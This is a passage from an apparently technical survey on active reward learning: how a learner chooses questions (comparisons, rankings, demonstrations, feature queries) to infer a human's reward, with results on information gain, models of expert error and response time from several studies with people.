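The active version can offer the designer a choice between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to buying the $6 overnight flight and the other to buying an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither but prefers the second, so the learner finds out that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Restricting the options helps because, when the best behaviour is among them, her choice reveals little about how the rest compare.

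Asking the designer to compare two candidates at a time can reveal far more than asking for a choice from the full set. Suppose there are 100 candidates and the designer never makes a mistake. If the designer always chooses from the full set, the answer is always the same, so the learner gets at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however often it asks. If the learner asks about pairs, it can eventually find the complete order of the candidates. There are 100! possible orders, so it can get up to log₂ 100!, or about 525 bits.

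The answer model is the usual exponential one, applied to the behaviour that each candidate produces:

P(w | r\*, query) ∝ exp(β · E[r\*(ξ)]).

Here r\* is the true reward, w is the chosen candidate, and the average is over the trajectories ξ that the agent follows in the training environment when it optimises w. A candidate can be chosen even if it would fail badly in other environments, and the learner accounts for this.

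The learner looks for the set of candidates with the highest information gain. A pool of 100 contains about 75 million sets of five, far too many to check, so the learner starts with one random candidate and keeps adding the one that raises the information gain most. This takes only a few hundred evaluations. The learner computes every candidate's behaviour in advance, so the designer doesn't have to wait while it plans.

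Two reward functions that differ in many ways can be hard to choose between, so Mindermann and colleagues add another type of question, in which the learner fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, perhaps with sliders. They call this a feature query, though the designer specifies how much a feature should count, not whether it matters. The learner chooses which weights to leave open and what values to give the others. It considers 9 possible settings when one weight is open and 27 when three are.

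### What the designer's choices taught the learner

Mindermann and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 hot or cold objects, and had to approach the hot ones and avoid the cold ones. The learner asked 20 questions about a single training environment. The researchers then measured its regret in 100 new environments with the same true reward.

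Even with randomly chosen candidates, small sets led to lower regret than inverse reward design after only five questions. Large sets did better on the first question, because they quickly show what the best behaviour looks like. Small sets overtook them once the learner needed to know how the inferior behaviours compare. Choosing the sets by information gain reduced regret much further, and building them one candidate at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

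The candidates in a question can also be simpler than the true reward. In one test, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, while every candidate was a plain weighted sum. The learner could still infer the true reward, because it learns from the behaviour a candidate produces, not from its formula. But when the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a plain weighted sum, its uncertainty fell to a low level while its regret in new environments stayed high.

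None of the experiments compared these questions with ordinary comparisons of trajectories, but Mindermann and colleagues give two reasons to expect an advantage. There are usually far fewer plausible reward functions than trajectories to search through. Each behaviour on offer is also optimal for some reward function, so it should be easier to understand than a random trajectory, though they would need to test this with people. The method can't learn about anything missing from the training environment. If there is no lava, for example, the expert's choices can't show how bad lava is. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the method.

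### Choosing the type of question

A learner can also decide at each step what type of question to ask. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents a learner that chooses between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes/no ratings. Each response divides trajectories into an accepted set and a rejected set.

| Expert's response | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a trajectory | The demonstrated one | All others from the same state |
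| Corrects a proposed trajectory | The corrected version | The proposed one |
| Picks one of two trajectories | The chosen one | The other |
| Says yes to a proposed trajectory | The proposed one | All others |
| Says no to a proposed trajectory | All others | The proposed one |

One formula then gives the probability of any response:

P(response | w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ)), over accepted ξ, ÷ Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ)), over accepted and rejected ξ,

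where φ(ξ) lists the features of trajectory ξ, added up over its steps. For a comparison, this is the familiar choice between two options. For yes/no ratings it needs an adjustment, because there are so many other trajectories that "no" would nearly always be the expected answer. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, gives the derivation, which replaces the sum over the other trajectories with their average.

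At each step, the learner takes a random sample of trajectories from the robot's current state and finds the most informative question of each type. It then asks the one with the highest value of

information gain ÷ log(cost).

Fitzgerald and colleagues use example costs, which they did not measure, of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes/no rating. Their rule divides information by the logarithm of cost, so it penalises high-cost queries much less than the plain ratio of information to cost they describe. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes/no rating but has to provide only 1.9 times as much information to be chosen over it.

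They tested INQUIRE with a simulated expert on four tasks:

- estimating a list of eight numbers directly, with no robot involved and no demonstrations allowed
- controlling a simple simulated robot, with eight weights to learn
- landing a spacecraft upright on a landing pad, with four weights
- placing toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza, with four weights.

In the last three tasks, the robot had either a new starting state for each question or the same one for all 20.

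When all question types had the same cost, INQUIRE started with one demonstration and then used comparisons, with an occasional further demonstration in the landing task. In the number task, it used corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then comparisons. With the costs included, it used many more yes/no questions.

Averaged over the tasks, INQUIRE learned better than learners that used only one type of question, and better than one that always asked for three demonstrations before moving on to comparisons. INQUIRE also had the best average accuracy relative to query cost. Its lead was clearest when the robot stayed in one state, because repeated demonstrations from the same state are nearly identical and a learner that keeps asking for them gains little new information.

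But mixing question types isn't always better. In Callaghan's later experiments with a harder pizza task, the learner could again choose between all four types. When it assumed the correct form of reward, asking only for demonstrations gave a final score of at least 0.998 out of 1 for each of the three forms he tried. Choosing between types did equally well for two forms and worse for the third (0.926). Callaghan notes that demonstrations may take people more effort, so this result is no reason to ask only for them.

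In these experiments the learner picks the type of question. If the person picks the type of feedback instead, that choice is also informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path near lava or switch the robot off. A learner that used the person's choice between the two as evidence, along with the feedback, ruled out more reward functions than one that used only the feedback. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person chose at random.

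### Six types of feedback on harder tasks

INQUIRE had at most eight weights to learn. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained neural networks as reward functions in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. They compared six types of feedback:

- rating a clip from 1 to 10
- comparing two clips
- demonstrating the task
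- correcting a clip
- describing a group of similar state-action pairs by giving it a score
- comparing two such groups.

For each type, a program produced the feedback from 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or from 10,000 groups. An agent then learned to maximise the resulting reward. The two types of feedback about groups generally did best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In three environments, some types of feedback led to agents as good as those trained on the true reward. In others, such as the swimming task and one with a four-legged robot, every type led to much worse agents than the true reward did.

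Groups were also the most robust to noise, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Metz and colleagues added the noise to the underlying reward before the program answered, so it mainly reversed close comparisons. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent's behaviour, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences.

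The simulation makes questions about whole classes of situations unrealistically easy to answer, which weakens this apparent evidence in their favour. The program scored each group by averaging the true reward over it. A person would face the same difficulty as with ADVISE's unlabelled clusters, and would also have to score groups numerically 10,000 times. A group's score also concerns single steps, whereas a rating or comparison covers a whole clip and leaves the learner to work out which steps mattered. The result may therefore be due as much to the finer detail of the answers as to their coverage.

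Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward can agree closely with the true one and still produce a poor agent, as happened with the four-legged robot. With a humanoid robot, the two rewards agreed much less, but the agent did nearly as well as an expert. So the accuracy of a learned reward, which many experiments report, is a doubtful substitute for testing the agent's behaviour.

Metz and colleagues combined all six types by averaging their reward models, either equally or with more weight on the more certain ones. The combination matched the best single type in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. They trained the six models separately in advance, so this doesn't test a learner that, like INQUIRE, decides what to ask next.

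### Ranking several options at once

A ranking of five options can carry up to 6.9 bits, compared with 1 bit for a comparison. The standard way to learn from rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The expert picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(ranking) = Πₖ exp(rₖ) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(rⱼ),

where rₖ is the value of the option in place k. Take three drives worth 2, 1 and 0. The expert puts the best one first with probability 0.67 and then picks the better of the other two with probability 0.73, so the correct ranking has a probability of 0.49. The learner can also split the ranking into its three pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, but this ignores the fact that they all came from the same answer.

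Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested whether rankings help in practice. Their expert was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. It judged which pictures of a simulated robot arm showed the most progress on a task. In each of 182 rounds, it answered four questions, each about a pair of pictures or a list of three to five. The table shows the trained robot's success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs. In the two-stage method, the model writes an analysis of each pair before it chooses.

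| Feedback | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
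| Single pairs, two-stage | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Oracle baseline | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Rankings had no consistent advantage over pairs, even though they can carry more information. Pairs did best on the drawer task and rankings did best on the other two, but the margins mean little with five runs and standard errors as high as 22 points. The two ways of using a ranking differed most on the button task with lists of five (26 against 7 per cent), but this difference was not significant after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.405).

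When the simulated expert answered only one question per round in the drawer task, with lists of three, average success fell to 49 per cent with Plackett–Luce and 55 per cent with split rankings, and individual runs ranged from complete failure to complete success. Rankings therefore did not make up for asking fewer questions.

One likely reason is that the judgements were not good enough. On the door and button tasks, the oracle baseline did far better than every format, so the quality of the judgements probably mattered more than the format. Longer lists are also more likely to contain pictures that are hard to tell apart. Katkuri and colleagues ran the model with its reasoning turned off, and long lists might work better with a stronger judge. They had already made the task easier by choosing goals that are visible in a picture, adjusting the camera and making the robot transparent.

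### When the expert does not follow the learner's model

GPT-5.6 Luna is a harder test than most simulated experts because it does not answer from a formula. In many experiments, the program that answers the questions shares most of its assumptions with the learner that interprets the answers.

| Experiment | How the expert answers | What the learner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and colleagues | Exponential model, β = 0.5 | Exponential model, β = 0.5 |
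| Fitzgerald and colleagues | Without errors, by a separate rule for each type | Exponential model, β = 20 for every type |
| Metz and colleagues | From the true reward, with or without added noise | A standard model for each type |
| Katkuri and colleagues | By judging pictures | Exponential model |

Mindermann and colleagues' results are therefore close to a best case. They show how much the learner can gain if its model of the designer is exactly right, including the error rate. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that designers answer questions about large sets as accurately as questions about small ones, which they call unrealistic.

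INQUIRE's expert differs a little more from the learner's model. It says yes to a trajectory if its reward is in the top quarter. If the rewards of the possible trajectories are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expert always says yes to a trajectory with a reward of 0.8, but the learner's formula gives that answer a probability of only 27 per cent. INQUIRE still did well, so a mismatch of this kind need not prevent good performance, although INQUIRE rarely asked yes/no questions unless the penalty for asking them was low.

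A wrong assumption about the form of the reward can do more damage. Callaghan gave the expert and the learner one of three reward forms each. The first had only a weight for each feature. The second added a target value for each feature, such as how much of the pizza the toppings should cover. The third, a grid, had separate weights for low, middle and high values. The table shows the learner's average final score in the harder pizza task when it could choose among all four question types.

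| Expert's reward | Learner assumes weights | Learner assumes grid | Learner assumes weights and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.999 | 0.630 | 0.960 |
| Grid | 0.762 | 0.999 | 0.705 |
| Weights and targets | 0.952 | 0.803 | 0.926 |

Four of the six mismatches led to clearly lower scores, and the results varied a lot between sessions. The other two did little harm, and one scored slightly higher than the matching form. In the spacecraft task, all the combinations ended up doing well. The effect of using the wrong form evidently depends on the task, and the right form for a person isn't known in advance.

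People also make systematic errors, which no single value of β describes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated experts who cared too little about the future, focused on the most intense moment of a trajectory, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The learner used the exponential model, without any information about these biases. Its regret was measured on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. With the first two biases combined, its regret from demonstrations was 0.37 when it assumed β = 1. Fitting β to the expert's earlier answers reduced the regret to 0.11. A learner given the exact biases reached 0.05, which is within the margin of error of the fitted result.

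Fitting β did not help with optimism. A lower β models the expert as more erratic, but an optimist errs consistently in one direction. All the candidate rewards explained a strongly optimistic expert's behaviour about equally badly, and an extremely short-sighted expert's behaviour about equally well. In both cases the learner could not identify the true reward, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped.

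A different type of question might help when an expert has mistaken beliefs about what will happen. Such an expert gives misleading demonstrations, because demonstrating requires planning, but can compare two finished trajectories without predicting anything. This is a good reason to use a separate answer model for each type of question, or at least a separate value of β.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with an expert whose demonstrations were almost random (β = 0.1) and whose comparisons were very reliable (β = 10). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and asked the wrong questions. Using the right β values was especially important here when choosing the question. When demonstrations were the most reliable type and the learner overestimated β for every type, using the right values mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing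 questions.

The best type of question can depend on β even if the expert answers every type equally reliably. Suppose a robot has to go to one of eight doors, and the learner has no idea which. The right door is worth 1, and the other seven doors and 48 dead ends are worth 0. The learner can ask for a demonstration, in which the expert may go to any door or dead end, or ask which of two doors is better.

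| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.02 bits | 0.04 bits |
| β = 6 | 2.5 bits | 0.24 bits |

A reliable expert goes straight to the right door, so the learner can learn nearly everything from a demonstration. It learns nothing when the expert ends up in a dead end, as an erratic expert mostly does. A comparison leaves out the dead ends, so it is the better question for an erratic expert, even though six out of eight comparisons are between two wrong doors. Ghosal and colleagues also found, in their grid mazes, that demonstrations work better with reliable experts and comparisons with erratic ones.

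This casts some doubt on INQUIRE's tendency to start with a demonstration. The learner assumes β = 20 for every question type, and its simulated expert demonstrates perfectly. That value would be too high for a person who struggles with the controls, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend testing a separate β for each type. They add that errors differ in kind as well as in number. A poor demonstration may still be good enough to complete the task, while a mistaken yes or no conveys the opposite of what the person meant.

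Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. But to fit β, the researchers had to tell people which reward to pursue, and outside an experiment the learner doesn't know the reward. Their learner also ignored how much time and effort each type of question takes.

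## Studies with people: which questions are quick and easy to answer

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, timed people as they answered three types of questions from a robot:

- a label query, in which the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right
- a demonstration query, in which the robot moves to a starting position and asks the person to show the skill from there
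- a feature query, in which the robot asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether the height of a bottle matters.

A label here is a judgment of a whole movement, not of a state-action pair. Before the robot experiment, the researchers ran one with people as the learners, on the theory that people can easily answer the kinds of questions that they themselves ask.

### When people are the learners

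Twelve people learned four tasks from videos. The tasks were abstract versions of making a sandwich, sorting laundry, adding salt, and scooping and pouring, with coloured shapes and blocks as props so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. For each task, they watched two demonstrations as often as they liked, asked the experimenter at least three questions, and then performed the task from two new starting arrangements. Each person asked roughly 41 questions in about 25 minutes. Of these, 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent label queries and 4 per cent demonstration queries.

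| Form of feature query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Must it have this value? | Does the top circle have to be green? | 35% |
| Does it matter at all? | Does it matter how I grasp the block? | 28% |
| May it have this value? | Can I use other colours? | 27% |
| What values may it have? | How far do I lower it? | 10% |

The answers to such questions apply every time someone does the task. Some of the questions were also about relations between objects, which makes them similar to relational queries. People mostly asked yes/no questions (81 per cent), and they often moved or pointed at something while asking.

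The 82 per cent partly reflects the set-up. Cakmak and Thomaz counted any general question about the task as a feature query, and people who can replay a video have less reason to ask for another demonstration. They also told participants not to ask what the tasks were for, because nobody could explain that to a robot. This is unfortunate for reward learning, where the learner is trying to find out the purpose of the task.

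Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2015), in *Asking useful questions*, also suspected that people prefer richer questions to label queries. They had participants look for a hidden arrangement of objects by asking questions in their own words. Unlike Cakmak and Thomaz, they calculated the information gain of each question.

### When a robot asks

In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. They demonstrated each skill twice by moving Simon's arm, then asked whether it had any questions, and it asked two. The experiment deliberately let the teachers decide when to take questions. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (2011) had cited earlier user studies in which a robot's constant questions made the interaction unpleasant.

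The table shows how many participants chose each type, and the average times.

| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Least smart | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Hardest to answer | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

The difference in smartness was significant (p = 0.001), but the difference in ease was not (p = 0.21). Eighteen people are too few to tell whether the types are equally easy. If 35 people had ranked them in the same proportions, the difference in ease would have been significant. Participants disagreed about which type was most informative to the robot (p = 0.94), partly because they understood "informative" in different ways.

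The average of 7.2 seconds for feature queries is misleading because a few participants, none of them native English speakers, did not understand Simon's question and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without these cases, the average was 4.1 seconds, close to the time for labels. Labels lose their advantage once the asking time is included, because Simon had to act out a whole movement before anyone could judge it. In total, a label took 17.4 seconds, a feature query 16.7 (13.6 without the misunderstandings), and a demonstration 31.4.

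Some people could not answer accurately with just yes or no. When the robot, Simon, asked whether it could pour from different heights, one participant felt unable to say either because "it depended". Another approved a way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Simon would have stored the approval as a plain yes. Some participants left out such details because they doubted that Simon would understand them. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest building robots that can interpret "sometimes". A relational query could go further and include the condition in the question, if the learner has a predicate for a full box.

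The researchers recommend that robots mainly use feature queries, but admit that these are the hardest to generate in a form people can understand. Simon did not have to generate any, since the researchers had scripted all six questions. They also used each type of question for only one skill, so some of the differences between question types may come from the skills. Simon did not learn from the answers, so the experiment can't show which type would have taught it most.

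### Comparisons between options that look the same

People generally find comparisons easy, but a learner can make them hard by choosing the wrong pairs. As Bıyık and colleagues proved, no pair scores higher under the volume-removal rule than two identical clips. The reason is visible in the formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the learner gives to the two possible answers, the score is

1 − p₁² − p₂².

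The score is highest, at 0.5, when the learner assigns both answers equal probability. It is the same whether the answer is uncertain because the learner has too little information about the reward or because the expert would have to guess.

Suppose a learner gives a probability of 0.6 to a cautious driver and 0.4 to a hurried one. It can show one of three invented pairs of clips.

| Pair | Cautious driver picks the first | Hurried driver picks the first | Volume removal | Information gain |
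|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Slightly different | 62% | 38% | 0.499 | 0.04 bits |
| Clearly different | 95% | 5% | 0.484 | 0.69 bits |

Volume removal ranks the pairs in exactly the wrong order, with the identical pair first. Information gain ranks the identical pair last, because it subtracts the expert's own uncertainty about the answer from the learner's.

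Earlier researchers still got good results with volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues think this is because the search usually fails to find the highest-scoring pair and gets stuck on another that scores lower but is more useful.

Fifteen people tested both rules in two simulated tasks (driving and tossing an object into a basket), and 12 tested them on a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features of the task by importance, to help them answer consistently. They then answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen which question. In all three tasks, they rated the information-gain questions as easier. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among these questions, a difference that was significant in the two simulated tasks. At the end of those two tasks, they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the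 information-gain questions.

An earlier user study shows the problems that bad questions can cause. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people train a robot arm either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. Many people struggled to steer the arm, and participants clearly preferred the system with comparisons, but they did not find it significantly easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to compute, for a total wait of more than 11 minutes, and one participant found the comparison questions hard to understand.

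That participant wanted the robot to say which aspect to look at, for example which movement avoids the obstacle better. In a later study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot did this. Some participants found it helpful to know which feature the robot was unsure about, but others did not know how much weight to give it or preferred to balance the features themselves. People who answered comparisons reported far less physical effort than a separate group who had corrected the robot by moving its arm (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale), though each group had only 12 people.

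### Ways to avoid a hard choice

Information gain depends on the answer model to predict which pairs are hard, and that prediction can be wrong. It therefore helps to let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues add the answer "about equal", using a number δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(first) · P(second),

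where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two clips. Suppose one clip is better by 1. With only two answers, the expert picks the worse clip 27 per cent of the time. With the third answer and δ = 1, this falls to 12 per cent, and the expert replies "about equal" 38 per cent of the time. In simulations, the third answer reduced mistakes under both rules. It helped volume removal most, because identical clips no longer have the highest score, but information gain still led to faster learning.

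Real people need an option to say they can't tell. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants said they couldn't distinguish about 60 per cent of the most similar pairs. When they did state a preference, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level of similarity, so people seem to know fairly well when they can't tell. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), the learner selected the pairs for which several reward models' predictions differed most. These pairs often looked identical to users, so the researchers added a skip button and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs.

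A skipped question wastes the person's time, however. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difficulty of a question as information. In its distinguishability query, the expert sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to distinguish, and then says which trajectory they prefer in that pair only. Suppose the first pair is a gentle stop and a crash, and the second is a gentle stop and a slightly harder one. If the expert finds the first pair easier and prefers the gentle stop, the learner can infer that the expert prefers the gentle stop to the crash, and that this preference is stronger than any preference between the two stops in the second pair.

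Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard simulated tasks, especially control tasks where strength of preference matters. They expect the format to reduce mental effort, which is plausible because the expert never has to choose between the clips in the harder pair. But the expert must watch four clips instead of two. With four possible answers, each response provides at most 2 bits, the same per clip as an ordinary comparison. If watching takes most of the time, the format will save time only when it spares people enough difficult choices.

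People may also disagree about whether judging difficulty is easy. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020), annotators said which of two images would be easier to label. In a trial, one annotator found comparing easier than labelling on the first two questions but harder on the third.

### What the answering time reveals

The time a person takes to choose is another clue to strength of preference, and it costs almost nothing to record. Psychologists explain the link with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold, a, in favour of one of them. The average rate, v, is higher when the options differ more in value. In the simplest version, with noise of unit variance, the results are

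chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a / v) · tanh(av).

If v equals the gap in value, the first formula is the usual answer model with β = 2a. The second formula is not part of that model. The table uses a = 1.

| Gap in value | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

A learner that records only the choices could hardly distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 6, because the expert almost never makes a mistake in either case, but the average response time at a gap of 6 is half that at a gap of 3. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies the idea to learning reward functions, using a method designed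 so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response times as a signal of preference strength, without estimating their full distribution.

A slow answer can have other causes, though. The people who took longest to answer Simon's feature queries had misunderstood the question. Speed and ease may also be poor measures of importance. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, an annotator might well spot the spelling error faster than the dangerous medical advice.

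### Bits per second

Answering times matter for a simpler reason too, since a question that carries twice as much information is no bargain if it takes three times as long. INQUIRE took cost into account, but with costs that nobody had measured. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured them for two types of questions and had the learner maximise

information gain ÷ expected seconds to answer.

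Their learner has to classify words as positive or negative, so it learns a dividing line and not a reward. Each word is a list of 300 numbers taken from an existing language model, plus a constant 1. In this space, the score that people give a word rises roughly in a straight line with its distance from the boundary between positive and negative words. They therefore write

score(x) = a · (x·θ) + b + noise,

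where x is the word's list of numbers, θ describes the boundary, and a and b are constants. With a suitable distribution for the noise, this leads to three answer models:

- **Label.** The chance of "positive" follows a logistic curve in x·θ.
- **Selection.** The person picks the most positive word in a list and labels it. The chance of picking word i follows the usual exponential answer model, with k xᵢ·θ as the exponent, where k is a divided by the scale of the noise. For the most negative word, k changes sign.
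- **Ranking.** The person orders the whole list and marks where the positive words end. The chance of an order follows the Plackett–Luce model.

A ranking with its mark also labels every word. Four words allow 120 different answers, or up to 6.9 bits, compared with 3 bits for a selection from four and 1 bit for a label.

To measure the times, they recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant answered 20 selection questions and 20 ranking questions, plus some easy ones that served as checks. After the checks, 83 people remained for selection and 63 for ranking. For a list of n words, the fitted times in seconds were

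selection: 4.01 + 0.63n

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n.

Straight lines fitted the answer times better than a logarithmic curve for selection or a quadratic one for ranking. But the length of the list explained only 11 per cent of the variation in individual times for selection and 37 per cent for ranking. After adjusting for list length, the questions that the learner chose late in training took no longer to answer than the early ones. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) uses a similar rule of thumb, counting a choice between two items as one unit of effort and a ranking of k items as k units.

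The next table combines these times with the number of answers that the learner needed to classify 75 per cent of the words correctly.

| Question | Answers needed | Seconds each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Select from four words and label | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking four words cut the number of answers by 85 per cent but the time by only 42 per cent, and selection did slightly better. For selection, bits per second were highest with three words. With ten words, the learner improved more per answer but less per second than with three. For rankings, bits per second kept rising up to ten words, the longest list considered. Choosing questions by bits per second reduced the total learning time by more than 57 per cent compared with well-chosen labels.

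This saving is uncertain. The participants ranked lists of two to eight words, so the time for ten words, about 44 seconds, is an extrapolation. They also answered no plain label questions, and the 4.37 seconds given for a label matches the average of the two fitted lines at n = 1. If a label takes 3 seconds instead, the saving falls from 57 to about 37 per cent. The best question also depends on the interface. With different assumed times, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that selecting from two words was best.

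The larger problem is that only the times came from these participants. A program supplied the answers used to train the learner, by drawing a random score for each word from a distribution based on earlier ratings. The program can rank ten words without getting tired or losing track, but people may not be able to. Of 101 participants, 38 failed at least one ranking check and only 18 failed a selection check, even though the checks used only pairs such as "happy" and "sad". This is weak evidence, because a ranking answer has more parts to get wrong. In a second test, on the beauty of landscape photographs, the learner needed 84 per cent fewer rankings than labels to reach 63 per cent accuracy. These answers were also simulated, and nobody measured how long it takes to rank photographs.

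*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which real people answered the questions and each method had 21 minutes. They compared simulated robot behaviours either in groups or in pairs. Groups led to an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs. This suggests that richer questions can also give better results in the same amount of time. But the study was small, most participants already knew this kind of machine learning, and the researchers had told them what counted as good behaviour.

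### From pouring cereal to expert judgement

Nearly everyone is an expert on pouring cereal or on whether "terrified" is a negative word. They understand each case immediately, so the measured times mostly reflect how long they take to answer. A specialist may also need time to study each case before answering.

The time then depends much more on what the person has to look at. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of an assistive robot for people with paralysis and gave feedback through a questionnaire, comparisons, and comments in their own words. They made about 41 of the 153 comparisons needed to cover every pair before reaching the 30-minute limit. That is one every 44 seconds, whereas selecting from two words takes about five seconds by the fitted formula. The comparisons also caused severe fatigue. Participants could comment at whatever length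 they wanted, and their comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

Long reading times could change which question is best. Suppose a cardiologist needs two minutes to read a patient's record and three seconds to label it as high or low risk. Labelling four records takes a little over eight minutes and gives at most 4 bits. Ranking the same four records and marking where high risk ends might add only a few seconds and give up to 6.9 bits. Ranking would then compare much more favourably with labelling than it does for words, provided the cardiologist can keep four records in mind. If not, the time spent rereading could cancel the gain.

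A cardiologist can answer a relational query about high blood pressure without consulting the records, but has to think about every patient who fits the description, including the exceptions. Of the queries timed in these studies, Simon's feature queries are the most similar. People answered them in about four seconds when they understood them, but those queries were about a bottle that the person could see. A cardiologist who answers that quickly may have overlooked an exception, and we can't tell from the answering time alone.

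## Studies with people: asking for the reason behind a choice

A feature query can also follow a comparison. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two short drives, asked which one they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference.

### How a reason changes the learner's belief

The reward here is a weighted sum of features, such as speed, comfort and distance from other cars. A feature accounts for much of a preference if it has a large weight and the two clips differ a lot in it. The chance that the expert names feature f is therefore

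P(f | θ, q) = exp(β · θ_f · d_f) / Σ exp(β · θᵢ · dᵢ),

where θ_f is the weight of feature f, d_f is the size of the difference between the clips in that feature, and the sum covers all the features i. Reasons have their own β, separate from the one for comparisons. (The formula only makes sense for positive weights, because a feature that the expert strongly dislikes would otherwise be the least likely reason. When they fitted β to real answers, Basu and colleagues used the absolute value of the product.)

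With only two features, a reason may add nothing to the comparison. In the earlier example, an error-free choice of the gentle stop already shows that its extra comfort outweighs the lost seconds, so naming comfort as the reason is redundant. The reason helps more when one clip is better in both respects. Everyone then picks that clip, so the learner gains nothing from the comparison, but the reason still shows which advantage counted for more.

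With three features, a reason can distinguish drivers who would make the same choice. In this invented example, one clip is slower, more comfortable and further from other cars than the other, each by 1 unit. The expert picks the slower clip and gives comfort as the reason, and β is 1 for both answers.

| Candidate reward | Weights on speed, comfort, distance | Belief before | After the choice | After the reason |
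|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort-minded | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Distance-minded | 1, 0, 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Hurried | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The comfort-minded and distance-minded drivers both pick the slower clip 73 per cent of the time, so repeating this comparison would never tell them apart. But the comfort-minded driver names comfort as the reason with probability 0.67, compared with 0.09 for the distance-minded driver. The entropy of the learner's belief falls from 1.58 bits to 1.47 after the choice and to 0.86 after the reason.

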